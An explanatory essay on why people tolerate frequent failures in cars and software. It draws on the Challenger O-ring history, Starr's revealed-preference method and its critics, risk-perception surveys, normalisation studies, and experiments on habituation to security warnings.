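# Why people accept routine failures in cars and software, and how that acceptance shapes regulation

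## What does it mean for a failure to be treated as normal?

A routine failure is a malfunction, crash or breach that happens often enough for users and makers to expect it. Road traffic and software both produce many such failures. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Microsoft publishes fixes for security holes in its products on the second Tuesday of every month, which system administrators call Patch Tuesday. Neither fact causes much alarm, and people keep driving to work and installing the updates. Yet the same societies ask for strict rules on technologies that have harmed far fewer people. Psychologists, sociologists and scholars of regulation have asked how frequent failure comes to seem ordinary, and whether governments regulate less strictly as a result.

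The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, estimates that road deaths fell by about 6.7 per cent in 2025, from 39,254 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). The decline continued in the first half of 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths and a fatality rate of 1.02 (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 10 November 2026). That rate was the lowest since 2014, according to Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026). The National Safety Council, a non-profit body, gives higher figures for the same six months, 18,460 deaths and a rate of 1.12, in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. The Council includes people who die up to 100 days after a crash, and deaths on private ground such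 as parking lots and driveways. NHTSA's estimate works out at about 93 deaths a day, and the Council's at about 102.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* presented the year's toll as good news, although the text under that headline calls the rate the second lowest on record. The announcement's tone is poor evidence of whether Americans accept these deaths, because 2,614 fewer people died than the year before, and even an agency that considered every death unacceptable would have reason to announce that.

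### Four attitudes that look alike

The fact that someone gets into a car every morning does not show why the risk does not stop them. They may have weighed the danger against the benefit and approve of the trade-off. They may be habituated, so that they no longer notice a warning they have met many times. They may be resigned, meaning that they put up with a harm without approving of it because they feel unable to change it. Or they may not know about the risk.

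Two space shuttle astronauts illustrate approval and ignorance. Story Musgrave told the Academy of Achievement that he had always known the risks were very high, and described the vehicle as a butterfly strapped onto a rocket. He expected the fragile machine to have an accident sooner or later even if the team did its best, and he flew anyway. His approval depended on that effort, and it troubled him that the accident, when it came, was due to negligence. John Young, the chief of the Astronaut Office, wrote after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 about "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", although engineers had been arguing over it for more than eight years. Until the accident, both men kept working in a programme that flew with the seal, so their behaviour would have looked the same to an observer.

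Two reader comments on *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, a 2016 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, illustrate habituation and resignation. The first described users who see so many error messages they cannot act on that they click "OK" on all of them. One of the commenter's clients lost a company's entire email archive, reported having seen an error message, and was astonished to be asked what it had said. The second commenter asked what an employee should do who notices problems but has nowhere to log them and no one willing to look into them, and suggested that staff in such a place cope only by becoming as dim as their colleagues. This is resignation, because the employee still notices the problems and dislikes them. These anecdotes do not show how common either attitude is.

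The differences matter for regulation because people with different attitudes are likely to respond to different things. A person who approves of the trade-off may oppose a costly rule even when fully informed. Information might change the mind of a person who did not know. A resigned person would welcome a rule but sees no point in asking for one, and a habituated person may need a new event to notice the hazard again. Economists and risk analysts sometimes infer which risks people find acceptable from the risks they live with, a method called revealed preference. If they look only at behaviour, they count all four attitudes as approval.

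### The individual, the organisation and the public

Failure can become normal at three levels, and the process need not be the same at each.

People learn mostly from personal experience, which is a bad guide to rare events. At the 2025 rate, there is about one death for every 91 million miles driven. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 7,000 years to cover that distance. A driver can therefore learn almost nothing about the national toll from decades of uneventful trips, though those trips may well feel like proof of safety.

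An organisation has standards, tests, files and meetings, and somebody signs the decision to go ahead. The public has no such formal process, so its tolerance appears indirectly, in opinion surveys, news coverage, votes and the sums that legislators will spend. It also appears in shared assumptions such as motonormativity, the assumption that travel means driving, which leads people to excuse harms from cars that they condemn elsewhere. Individuals, organisations and the public can also disagree about a failure. An engineer may be frightened when managers are not, and managers may worry about a defect that customers have never heard of.

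### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

The best-known account of normalisation inside an organisation is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. It studies the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

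The contractor Morton Thiokol supplied the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty kept hot gas away from the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, though it was designed to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

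On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. Nobody raised this at the review before the next launch. In February 1984 a flight came back with damage at two joints, and this time engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. Although the design had ruled out any erosion, NASA relied on this margin of about five per cent to accept the possibility of more, up to a permitted depth, and kept flying.

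Damage on a space shuttle flight in April 1985 went well past the accepted limit. One sealing ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, and gas had reached the backup ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. He waived it because engineers blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure to reveal a bad seal, and they had since raised the pressure. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the joint's putty, which let more gas through to the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 88 per cent.

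To explain how competent people could watch this and conclude that the shuttle was safe, Vaughan, in *System Effects*, points to the order in which the information reached them. Some signals were mixed, as when a damaged ring was followed by a flight with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, as with the damage after an exceptionally cold launch in January 1985. Others became routine, so frequent that the damage looked like the machine behaving as predicted. Each safe return then strengthened the belief that the problem did not threaten the flight.

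The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected officials' claim of a safety factor of three, which they based on erosion having reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands, but its designers meant the beam not to crack at all, so there is no safety factor. The erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, and without that understanding nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

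On the evening before the launch, with a forecast far below freezing, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at joint temperatures under 53°F, the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's managers questioned their data, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. The group had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the Commission later added the undamaged flights, it found that damage had occurred on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. NASA had been treating the undamaged flights as reassurance, but including them in the comparison would have shown the danger of cold.

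Vaughan adds two conditions that kept the process going. One is a "culture of production", in which budgets and launch dates shaped which decisions seemed reasonable. The other is structural secrecy, in which the division of work hid the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone needing to conceal it. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the seals had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature by the time it reached the top-level review. Given what Young wrote, Vaughan goes too far in saying that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and their history, but structural secrecy explains Young's ignorance rather well.

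### Why this differs from trading safety for profit

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers". Her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes this model, in which a firm knowingly breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it is likely to lose. Vaughan concluded instead that NASA's managers and engineers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly. She had examined the three most controversial apparent violations and discovered that each had followed NASA's own rules, under which even waivers were a formal procedure. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review by the consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her account of this work.

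The Commission found that Marshall broke a written requirement to report the launch constraint to the next level of management, and that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Some critics have also argued that Thiokol's managers were thinking about their next contract on the night of the decision. So the case involved more rule-breaking, and perhaps more self-interest, than Vaughan's summary suggests.

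Two other facts still support her. NASA did halt flights for dangers it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, so schedule pressure alone cannot explain why it tolerated the O-ring problems. After 1986, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early, yet in 2003 the agency lost the shuttle Columbia to falling foam insulation, another fault it had watched for years and classed as tolerable. If a few calculating individuals had been the cause, replacing them should have helped more than it did.

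A heavier fine may deter a firm that calculates whether to break the rules, but it will do little to people who think they are already complying. For this reason, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that extra rules alone are unlikely to stop deviance from becoming normal. The paper also concedes that the whole literature relies on case studies of famous disasters, which show how normalisation works but not how often it ends in disaster. Organisations that rightly tolerate an anomaly for twenty years are rarely investigated.

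### From the organisation to the public

Vaughan told the magazine Astronomy that normalisation of deviance is an organisational phenomenon. Outside engineering, she has applied it to Enron, drug use in professional athletics and the abuse of prisoners in Iraq, all of which involve groups with their own rules. Other writers have used the term less carefully. Schneier used it for IT staff who knowingly ignore procedures, and one of his readers objected, quoting Vaughan at length, that she had described nearly the opposite. Another reader proposed everyday driving as the leading example. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, has applied the idea to the sale of defective software.

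Extending the concept to a whole population requires separate evidence. The public never wrote down a standard for road deaths from which it could then depart, and it holds no review at which someone accepts the risk. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle and took the absence of disaster as a sign of safety. People die on the roads every day, so if the public is calm about it, the reason must be something other than a run of good luck. "Risk normalisation" is a better name for the public version, meaning a fall in perceived risk as a technology becomes common. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, since it can't be determined from the Challenger records.

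### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis connecting acceptance to regulation is that frequent failure lowers public concern, and that lower concern weakens political demand for safety rules. Either part could be wrong while the other holds. People might grow used to crashes while legislators tighten the rules anyway, or they might stay worried while legislators do nothing.

Weak rules have four possible explanations that don't involve normalisation. People may reasonably accept failures because cars and software are so useful, in which case those who know most about the harm should be about as tolerant as everyone else. Industry may be able to block rules that a worried public wants. Courts may limit what regulators can require, or what injured people can recover, regardless of public opinion. Or there may be no affordable remedy, in which case demand for rules should rise soon after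 someone invents one. More than one explanation can apply at once. For example, people who have watched an industry defeat several bills may become resigned, and their silence will then look like consent.

Lax regulation may also cause low concern, because weak rules allow frequent failures and people get used to what they see often. Researchers cannot tell from a survey taken at one moment which caused the other, but the order of events is more informative. The hypothesis that acceptance weakens regulation gains support if concern fell before the rules weakened or stalled. Cases where the rules were weak even though the public stayed worried throughout count against it.

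## Why do people fear some technologies more than others that kill more people?

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used accident records to estimate how much danger the public will accept in return for the benefits of a technology, a method known as revealed preference. His paper in the journal Science assumed that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns in the deaths that technologies cause, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction (quoted in Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975).

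Starr measured the risk of each activity in deaths per person per hour of exposure, which puts a short flight and a daily commute on the same scale. He measured the benefit in money per person.

### Deaths per hour on the road

Public Purpose's *Annual US Street & Highway Fatalities* lists 51,559 road deaths and 965,132 million vehicle miles for 1967, which can serve as an example for estimating the risk of motor vehicles. Converting those miles into hours people spent in vehicles requires assuming an average speed and number of people per vehicle, say 30 miles an hour and 1.5 people.

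965,132 million miles × 1.5 ÷ 30 ≈ 48,300 million person-hours

51,559 deaths ÷ 48,300 million person-hours ≈ 1.07 deaths per million person-hours

The result depends on the assumed average speed, and at 40 miles an hour it would be about 1.4. The calculation also includes the pedestrians who died but not the hours they spent near traffic.

For comparison, roughly one American in a hundred died each year in the 1960s, mostly of disease, which is about 1.1 deaths per million person-hours. Starr noticed that the two rates were close and suggested that people use the risk of disease as a psychological yardstick for other risks. Because so many people travelled by car, he thought the level of road risk probably reflected what society truly judged acceptable.

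Two of Starr's other findings became better known. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Accepted risk also seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Starr was more cautious about these figures than many who cited him. The Stanford biologist Joshua Lederberg had discussed the paper in a newspaper column. In a letter to Lederberg from UCLA in January 1970, Starr complained that he had "made no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". He had described the balance that society had struck in the past, and he called the analysis approximate and exploratory.

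### The numbers under a second look

Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in a paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria. They kept his methods and used a computer to find the best-fitting curves. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5 instead of eight. For involuntary activities the power was about six, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 64.

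Starr based the involuntary curve on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he placed that point arbitrarily, and Otway and Cohen left it out. They warned that a curve through the remaining three would change greatly if any one of them moved. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so the ratio between them depended on where one measured it. Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control matters to people, but called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative.

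Starr's other evidence for the cube came from miners, whose accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that a worker in a perfectly safe job still earns a wage, so only part of a miner's pay can be compensation for danger. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another pays $3.00 and has twice as many accidents. Total pay is only 20 per cent higher at the second mine, so risk seems to rise much faster than pay. But if $2.00 of each wage pays for ordinary work, the compensation for danger doubles from $0.50 to $1.00, just as the risk does. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 from the miners' actual wages, the relationship became roughly a straight line. They also found that large coal mines generally paid better than small ones, although the small ones had more accidents.

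The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industries instead and got about $100, but did not claim that either method was right. Under Starr's cubic rule, this tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk of electricity by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

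### Why living with a risk does not show acceptance

The main problem with the method, which better data would not have solved, is that a choice shows only how a person ranks the available options. Someone who drives twenty miles to work because there is no bus has shown that they prefer driving to losing the job. This doesn't show how they would rank a safer car that no manufacturer sells, or a safer road that the county has not built. The national death count also includes pedestrians, some of whom have never driven.

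By 1967, legislators were already trying to reduce the risk of dying in a car, which Starr's method of revealed preference treats as accepted. Congress had passed a car safety law the year before. The death rate fell from 5.34 per 100 million miles in 1967 to 1.10 in 2025. An analyst using this method would have to call both rates acceptable, because people lived with both.

Otway and Cohen added that people respond to the risk they perceive, but accident records show only the actual risk. Rising participation is also ambiguous. Starr had plotted the growth of car travel against its falling risk, but Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income roughly quadrupled while participation grew about sevenfold. People may have travelled more by car simply because they could afford to.

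As Otway and Cohen acknowledged, revealed preference has one clear advantage in that it deals with decisions people actually made. Survey answers have no consequences for the respondent. But researchers can at least use a survey to ask people whether they are satisfied with a risk.

### The 1978 survey

In a 1978 study called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues questioned 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, including some members' husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeats the study and describes the original procedure in detail.

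Participants rated 30 activities and technologies, ranging from bicycles and food colouring to surgery and nuclear power. Some judged the total benefit of each to society, ignoring its risks, while others judged the risk of dying from it, ignoring its benefits. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item judged twice as risky as the lowest would get 20.

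Everyone then decided whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where further safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve, and stated that an unacceptable risk called for "serious action, such as legislation". Calling cars too risky was therefore close to demanding regulation.

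Participants considered half of the risks too high and only 40 per cent acceptable. Existing risks had little relation to benefits, which counts against the view that society has already balanced the two. The risk levels that participants would have accepted were modestly correlated with benefit (0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups). This partly supports Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk from useful things, but not his assumption that present risk levels show how much they tolerate.

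### Dread and the unknown

To find out why some hazards seemed worse than others, the researchers also asked participants to rate every item on nine seven-point scales. Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, when participants considered a hazard new, they also tended to think that the people exposed to it knew little about it. The researchers reduced the nine scales to two dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces overlapping measures with a few underlying ones.

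Researchers now call these dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard has high dread risk if it seems catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary, and if people feel a gut-level fear of it. It has high unknown risk if it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Lack of control was associated mainly with unknown risk in the 1978 study, but with dread risk in the repeat study, where involuntariness contributed about equally to both.

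The average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants place cars and nuclear power as follows.

| Scale | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power | Average of all 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 3.04 | 5.08 | 2.85 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 2.23 | 4.39 | 3.59 |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) among those exposed | 2.14 | 3.59 | 2.99 |
| Known (1) to unknown (7) in science | 2.15 | 2.47 | 2.40 |
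| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 4.41 | 2.19 | 4.32 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 5.70 | 3.73 | 5.33 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 4.10 | 5.97 | 3.19 |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 2.56 | 5.28 | 2.84 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 4.68 | 5.71 | 4.16 |

Nuclear power has the highest score of all 30 items on the scale from common to dreaded. Cars score slightly below average on that scale, although participants thought crashes more likely to be fatal than most of the other mishaps. People also consider the danger of cars old, immediate and well understood. In 1978, nuclear power was extreme on both dread and unknown risk, but it ranked only tenth on unknown risk in the repeat study. That shift could reflect risk normalisation, though Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both samples were too small for a statistical comparison.

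### Cars seem less frightening, but not safe enough

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans in August 2013 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $3 each. They excluded eight people who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits. All 75 then completed the other tasks.

Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles a score of 50, even though cars kill far more people. Only handguns scored higher than nuclear power. Participants still considered cars risky, ranking them sixth out of 30, just below police work. They rated the two technologies about equally beneficial, with scores of 60 for vehicles and 58 for nuclear power.

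Participants rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, but they wanted a larger safety improvement in motor vehicles. Those who had judged risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, and those who had judged benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. For nuclear power, the figures were 2.5 and 2.7. Fox-Glassman and Weber calculated an acceptable level of risk by dividing the perceived risk by the improvement people wanted. This level was between 6 and 11 points for cars, depending on the group, and about 25 for nuclear power. By this measure, participants would accept more danger from nuclear power, which they dreaded, than from the cars they used every day.

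This weakens the claim that people are content with the risk of driving. Someone can feel calm in a car, keep driving, and still think that cars should be several times safer. Low dread may explain the calm, but it does not show that people approve of the risk. Of the four attitudes, resignation fits these answers better than considered acceptance of the trade-off, although the survey did not ask people why they put up with the risk.

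The evidence is thin, however. One group also wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer and the other 7.1 times, and both wanted police work to be more than 12 times safer. Yet they wanted almost no reduction in the risk of handguns, which they had rated the most dangerous item on the list. These answers are hard to read as serious priorities for public safety. Both groups answered the same question about acceptability, so the difference between 7.9 and 4.7 for cars also gives some idea of how unstable the averages are.

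People with very different views can also produce the same average. Fox-Glassman and Weber used geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme answers but don't remove it. A mean of 7.9 could arise if everyone wanted cars about eight times safer, or if half were satisfied and the other half wanted them about 62 times safer. Across all 30 items, participants judged the present risk acceptable in 66 per cent of cases and too high in only 26 per cent. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that people are content with cars, but it can't establish what share of Americans want safer cars or how much they would pay for them.

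Dread and unknown risk also explain fear better than they explain tolerance. Together, they accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in perceived risk between the 30 items, but only 21 per cent of the variation in acceptable risk. Participants rated more dreaded hazards as riskier, as expected, but contrary to the theory, they also rated better-known hazards as riskier. This may be because they knew that smoking and handguns kill people. Fear of the unfamiliar therefore cannot by itself explain the ranking.

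### Are these fears mistakes?

If people fear nuclear power more than its death toll would justify, a government could try to correct them or treat the fear as a reason for stricter rules, depending on whether the fear is a mistake.

*Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) argues that much of the mismatch between fear and danger is a mistake. Zeckhauser and Viscusi, both economists, judge decisions by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. People depart from this standard in predictable ways. They overestimate rare causes of death such as tornadoes, underestimate common ones such as heart disease, and struggle to tell a risk of one in ten million from one in 100,000. Few parents would leave a sleeping baby alone at home during a ten-minute errand by car, although taking the baby on the drive is much more dangerous.

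Another example concerns the appeal of certainty. Suppose someone must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun and can pay to remove one bullet. In experiments, people typically offer more when the gun holds one bullet than when it holds three, because removing the only bullet guarantees survival. Yet removing a bullet lowers the chance of death by the same amount, one-sixth, in both cases. Someone with no heirs to provide for should, if anything, pay more when there are three bullets, because they are more likely to die and have no use for the money they saved.

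Errors in judging risk become expensive when governments base rules on them. Zeckhauser and Viscusi report that a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $200,000 for each life it saved, while a 1979 rule on a hormone in cattle feed cost up to $132 million per life. That $132 million could have saved 660 lives at the cabin rule's cost per life, if similar opportunities had existed. They think society overreacts to new technologies and puts too little effort into reducing familiar, voluntary risks, such as those from cars.

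In a 1987 article in Science, Slovic argued that ordinary people have a broader idea of risk than experts do, and that it includes legitimate concerns which expert assessments usually leave out. A death count doesn't show whether the victims had any control over the danger, shared in the technology's benefits, or died singly or all at once. People who care about these things can know which of two technologies kills more people and still fear the other one more.

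Catastrophe is the strongest of these concerns, because it can matter even to someone who cares only about the number of deaths. A technology that kills nobody for 99 years and 100,000 people in the hundredth averages 1,000 deaths a year, but its record would show none for the first 99 years. Anyone relying on that record would underestimate the danger, much as NASA's managers did when they trusted the shuttle's record of safe returns. A small number of past deaths from a potentially catastrophic technology is therefore weak evidence that people are wrong to fear it.

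The possibility of catastrophe also limits one of Zeckhauser and Viscusi's arguments for tolerating unfamiliar risks. They compare a standard treatment that cures half of all patients with an experimental one that is equally likely to cure everyone or no one. For a single patient, the odds are the same. With two patients, a doctor who tries the experimental treatment first, and switches if it fails, will cure 1.25 on average, compared with one if both get the standard treatment. Strict rules on uncertain technologies can prevent this kind of learning. But the argument works only if the first failure is small enough to leave time to switch.

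Concerns about fairness are harder to dismiss as errors than Zeckhauser and Viscusi's general position might suggest, and they partly concede this. They write that a community that receives a prison or a sewage plant serving a much wider area rarely gets compensation, which results in severe inequity. They also admit that irrationality can be hard to distinguish from legitimate preference.

Control is a weaker reason to fear nuclear power more than cars. A driver can slow down or stay sober, but can do little about a drunk driver coming the other way. Zeckhauser and Viscusi suggest that deaths might fall significantly if drivers had a more realistic sense of what they can control. Pedestrians have even less control, and may not benefit at all from the car that hits them. The objection that nuclear power endangers people who did not choose it also applies to dangerous traffic.

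The two sides disagree less about cars. Zeckhauser and Viscusi think the risk gets too little attention, and people concerned with control and fairness have no reason to ignore those whom drivers endanger. The two sides still disagree about the remedy. Zeckhauser and Viscusi want individuals to pay more attention to their driving habits and governments to focus more on human mistakes than on equipment, though they accept that seat belt laws may be justified. The participants in the 2013 survey wanted safer vehicles, but nobody asked them whether drivers, manufacturers or the government should make the change.

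## Does repeated exposure to failure make people care less?

The surveys of 1978 and 2013 each measured fear at a single moment, so they can't show whether it fades as a technology becomes familiar. *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level* (Lima, Barnett and Vala, 2005) tested this idea by comparing countries. It used data from the International Social Survey Programme, which in 2000 had asked representative samples in 25 countries to rate the threat to the environment from a series of technologies and activities, such as the use of chemicals in farming. The paper compared each country's average ratings with economic indicators, mainly from the World Bank, of how common each technology was there and how fast it was growing.

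People saw less danger in a technology in countries where it was common, which Lima and colleagues call the societal normalisation effect. They saw more danger where it was growing fast, which the study calls the societal sensitivity effect. Perceived risk was highest in countries where a technology was still uncommon but had recently grown a lot. The study compared different countries in the same year and did not follow any of them over time. Its results therefore fit the idea that people are alarmed while a technology spreads and calm down once it is everywhere, but they don't show that this happens within a country.

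Environmental awareness appeared to link the spread of a technology to the lower sense of risk. Where a technology was common, people knew more about environmental hazards, and where they knew more, they saw less danger. The explanation in this line of research is that people play down a threat they cannot remove in order to live with it, which would mean that normalisation does not depend on forgetting the hazard.

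### A second test, on climate change

Luís, Vauclair and Lima (2018), in *Raising awareness of climate change causes?*, repeated the test with 46,221 people in 33 countries, surveyed between 2009 and 2011. They compared each country's carbon dioxide emissions per person with how dangerous its people thought climate change was for the environment. The correlation was −0.40, so emissions accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation between countries. Every extra ten tonnes per person went with a score 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale. Norway, with 11.7 tonnes per person, had the lowest score at 3.28, and the Philippines, with 0.9 tonnes, scored 4.01. Latvia did not fit the pattern, scoring only 3.35 with 3.6 tonnes.

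When the researchers added awareness to the model, the direct link between emissions and perceived risk disappeared. They measured awareness by asking only whether a hole in the earth's atmosphere causes climate change, and counted people who correctly said it does not as more aware. This is a narrow test of knowledge, and the paper gives average scores for fewer than 20 of the 33 countries, not including the United States. Also, people who confuse global warming with the ozone hole may simply be worried about both.

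The effect appeared among the quarter of respondents with the least concern for the environment and was undetectable among the quarter with the most. Luís and colleagues infer that concern protects people from normalisation. Alternatively, people with strong environmental views may call climate change dangerous wherever they live, which would leave little variation for emissions to explain.

A correlation between national averages also may not hold among the people within each country. In the 2018 data, respondents with more education and those living in cities saw slightly more danger from climate change, although some research finds that cities produce more emissions per person than the countryside. The order of cause and effect is also uncertain. When Luís and colleagues swapped awareness and perceived risk in their model, they still found a significant indirect effect, though the original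 order fitted better.

The hardest problem in linking acceptance to regulation is that countries where a technology is common may also control it better. Luís and colleagues suggest that developments in policy and risk management raised awareness in such countries. If so, people there may see less danger partly because regulation has made the technology safer.

### Living near the hazard

Studies of people who live beside a hazard avoid some of these problems. Lima (2004), in *On the influence of risk perception on mental health*, followed residents at different distances from a Portuguese waste incinerator for five years. She carried out 2,797 interviews with 906 people, in four rounds before the incinerator opened and four afterwards. Those closest to it saw more risk than those further away, but their estimates fell over time and their attitudes became less extreme. This is better evidence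 of normalisation than a comparison between countries, because it tracks change within one community. The study doesn't show whether the residents were adapting to a danger or discovering that they had overestimated it.

Luís, Pinho and colleagues (2016), in *Is it all about awareness?*, looked for the mental strategy behind such a change. They questioned 410 people in six places on the Portuguese coast, where the sea regularly damages property. People who felt informed about the danger were more likely to believe the authorities had taken the necessary protective measures, and people who held that belief judged hazards to be less likely. Because the sea defences needed frequent emergency repairs, the researchers regard this confidence as a "positive illusion" that helps people cope with something they cannot control.

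The pattern held for floods and storms but not for the other three common hazards in the study, or for tsunamis, which are very unlikely there. It appeared among permanent residents but not temporary ones. Permanent residents have more experience with the danger and more need to live with it. They may also have better reasons to trust the sea walls, because they have seen them hold in most storms. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

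### Why people stop noticing warnings

Experimenters can control people's exposure to computer security warnings much more closely. Many of these experiments draw on a theory of habituation in which the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first encounters it, then pays less attention to later stimuli that match it. If the theory is right, attention should recover after a break, as the model fades, and a warning that keeps changing its appearance should hold attention longer.

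In *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, Schneier (2015) wrote about an experiment that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each repetition.

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people while they looked at 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Activity in visual areas of the brain kept falling through all six showings. Tiredness probably wasn't the cause, because software screens that appeared only once, scattered through the session, still produced a stronger response in almost every area the researchers examined. Warnings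 produced more activity than ordinary screens in the anterior insula, a region associated with anxiety, but this response also weakened with repetition.

Because a single session in a scanner is very unlike ordinary computer use, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Four times a day, each person saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed. The changing warnings gained a symbol or a red background, or appeared with a jiggle or a zoom. Attention fell over the week, though less for the changing warnings. It partly recovered overnight, but the scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day. The overnight recovery was no stronger for the changing warnings.

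### From attention to behaviour

Vance and colleagues then tested whether people also disobey warnings more often as they see more of them. They built an app store and asked students to download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told students to reject any app with permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. Every student had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting.

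Of 134 students, 102 took part for long enough to be included in the results. They saw an average of 4.74 permission notices a day, about a third of which contained a forbidden request. At the start, students rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the 55 students whose notices always looked the same rejected 55 per cent, while the 47 whose notices kept changing rejected 76 per cent.

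The students still seemed to care. In a questionnaire at the end, they rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones such as setting an alarm. The 6.03 is an average across both groups, so those who saw identical notices may have been somewhat less concerned. Still, the experiment suggests that people can stay concerned about a danger while increasingly failing to act on it.

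Habituation can also spread to warnings that people have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports two field experiments and an fMRI study in which people who had got used to harmless notifications also paid less attention to new security warnings that resembled them. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the effect. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of about 40,000 Android users that found nearly 26 notifications a day, so people have many opportunities to become habituated.

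Some people ignore warnings for sensible reasons. One reader of Schneier's post said that the warnings he clicked through were always false alarms on sites where he had nothing to lose, and that he would heed the same warning on his bank's site. Another said he had never ignored his laptop's low-battery warning, however often he saw it, because it was useful and he could fix the problem. The students in the app store may likewise have noticed that no harm followed when they installed a risky app. People can therefore respond less to a warning because they have learned that it is of little use, as well as because they pay less attention to it.

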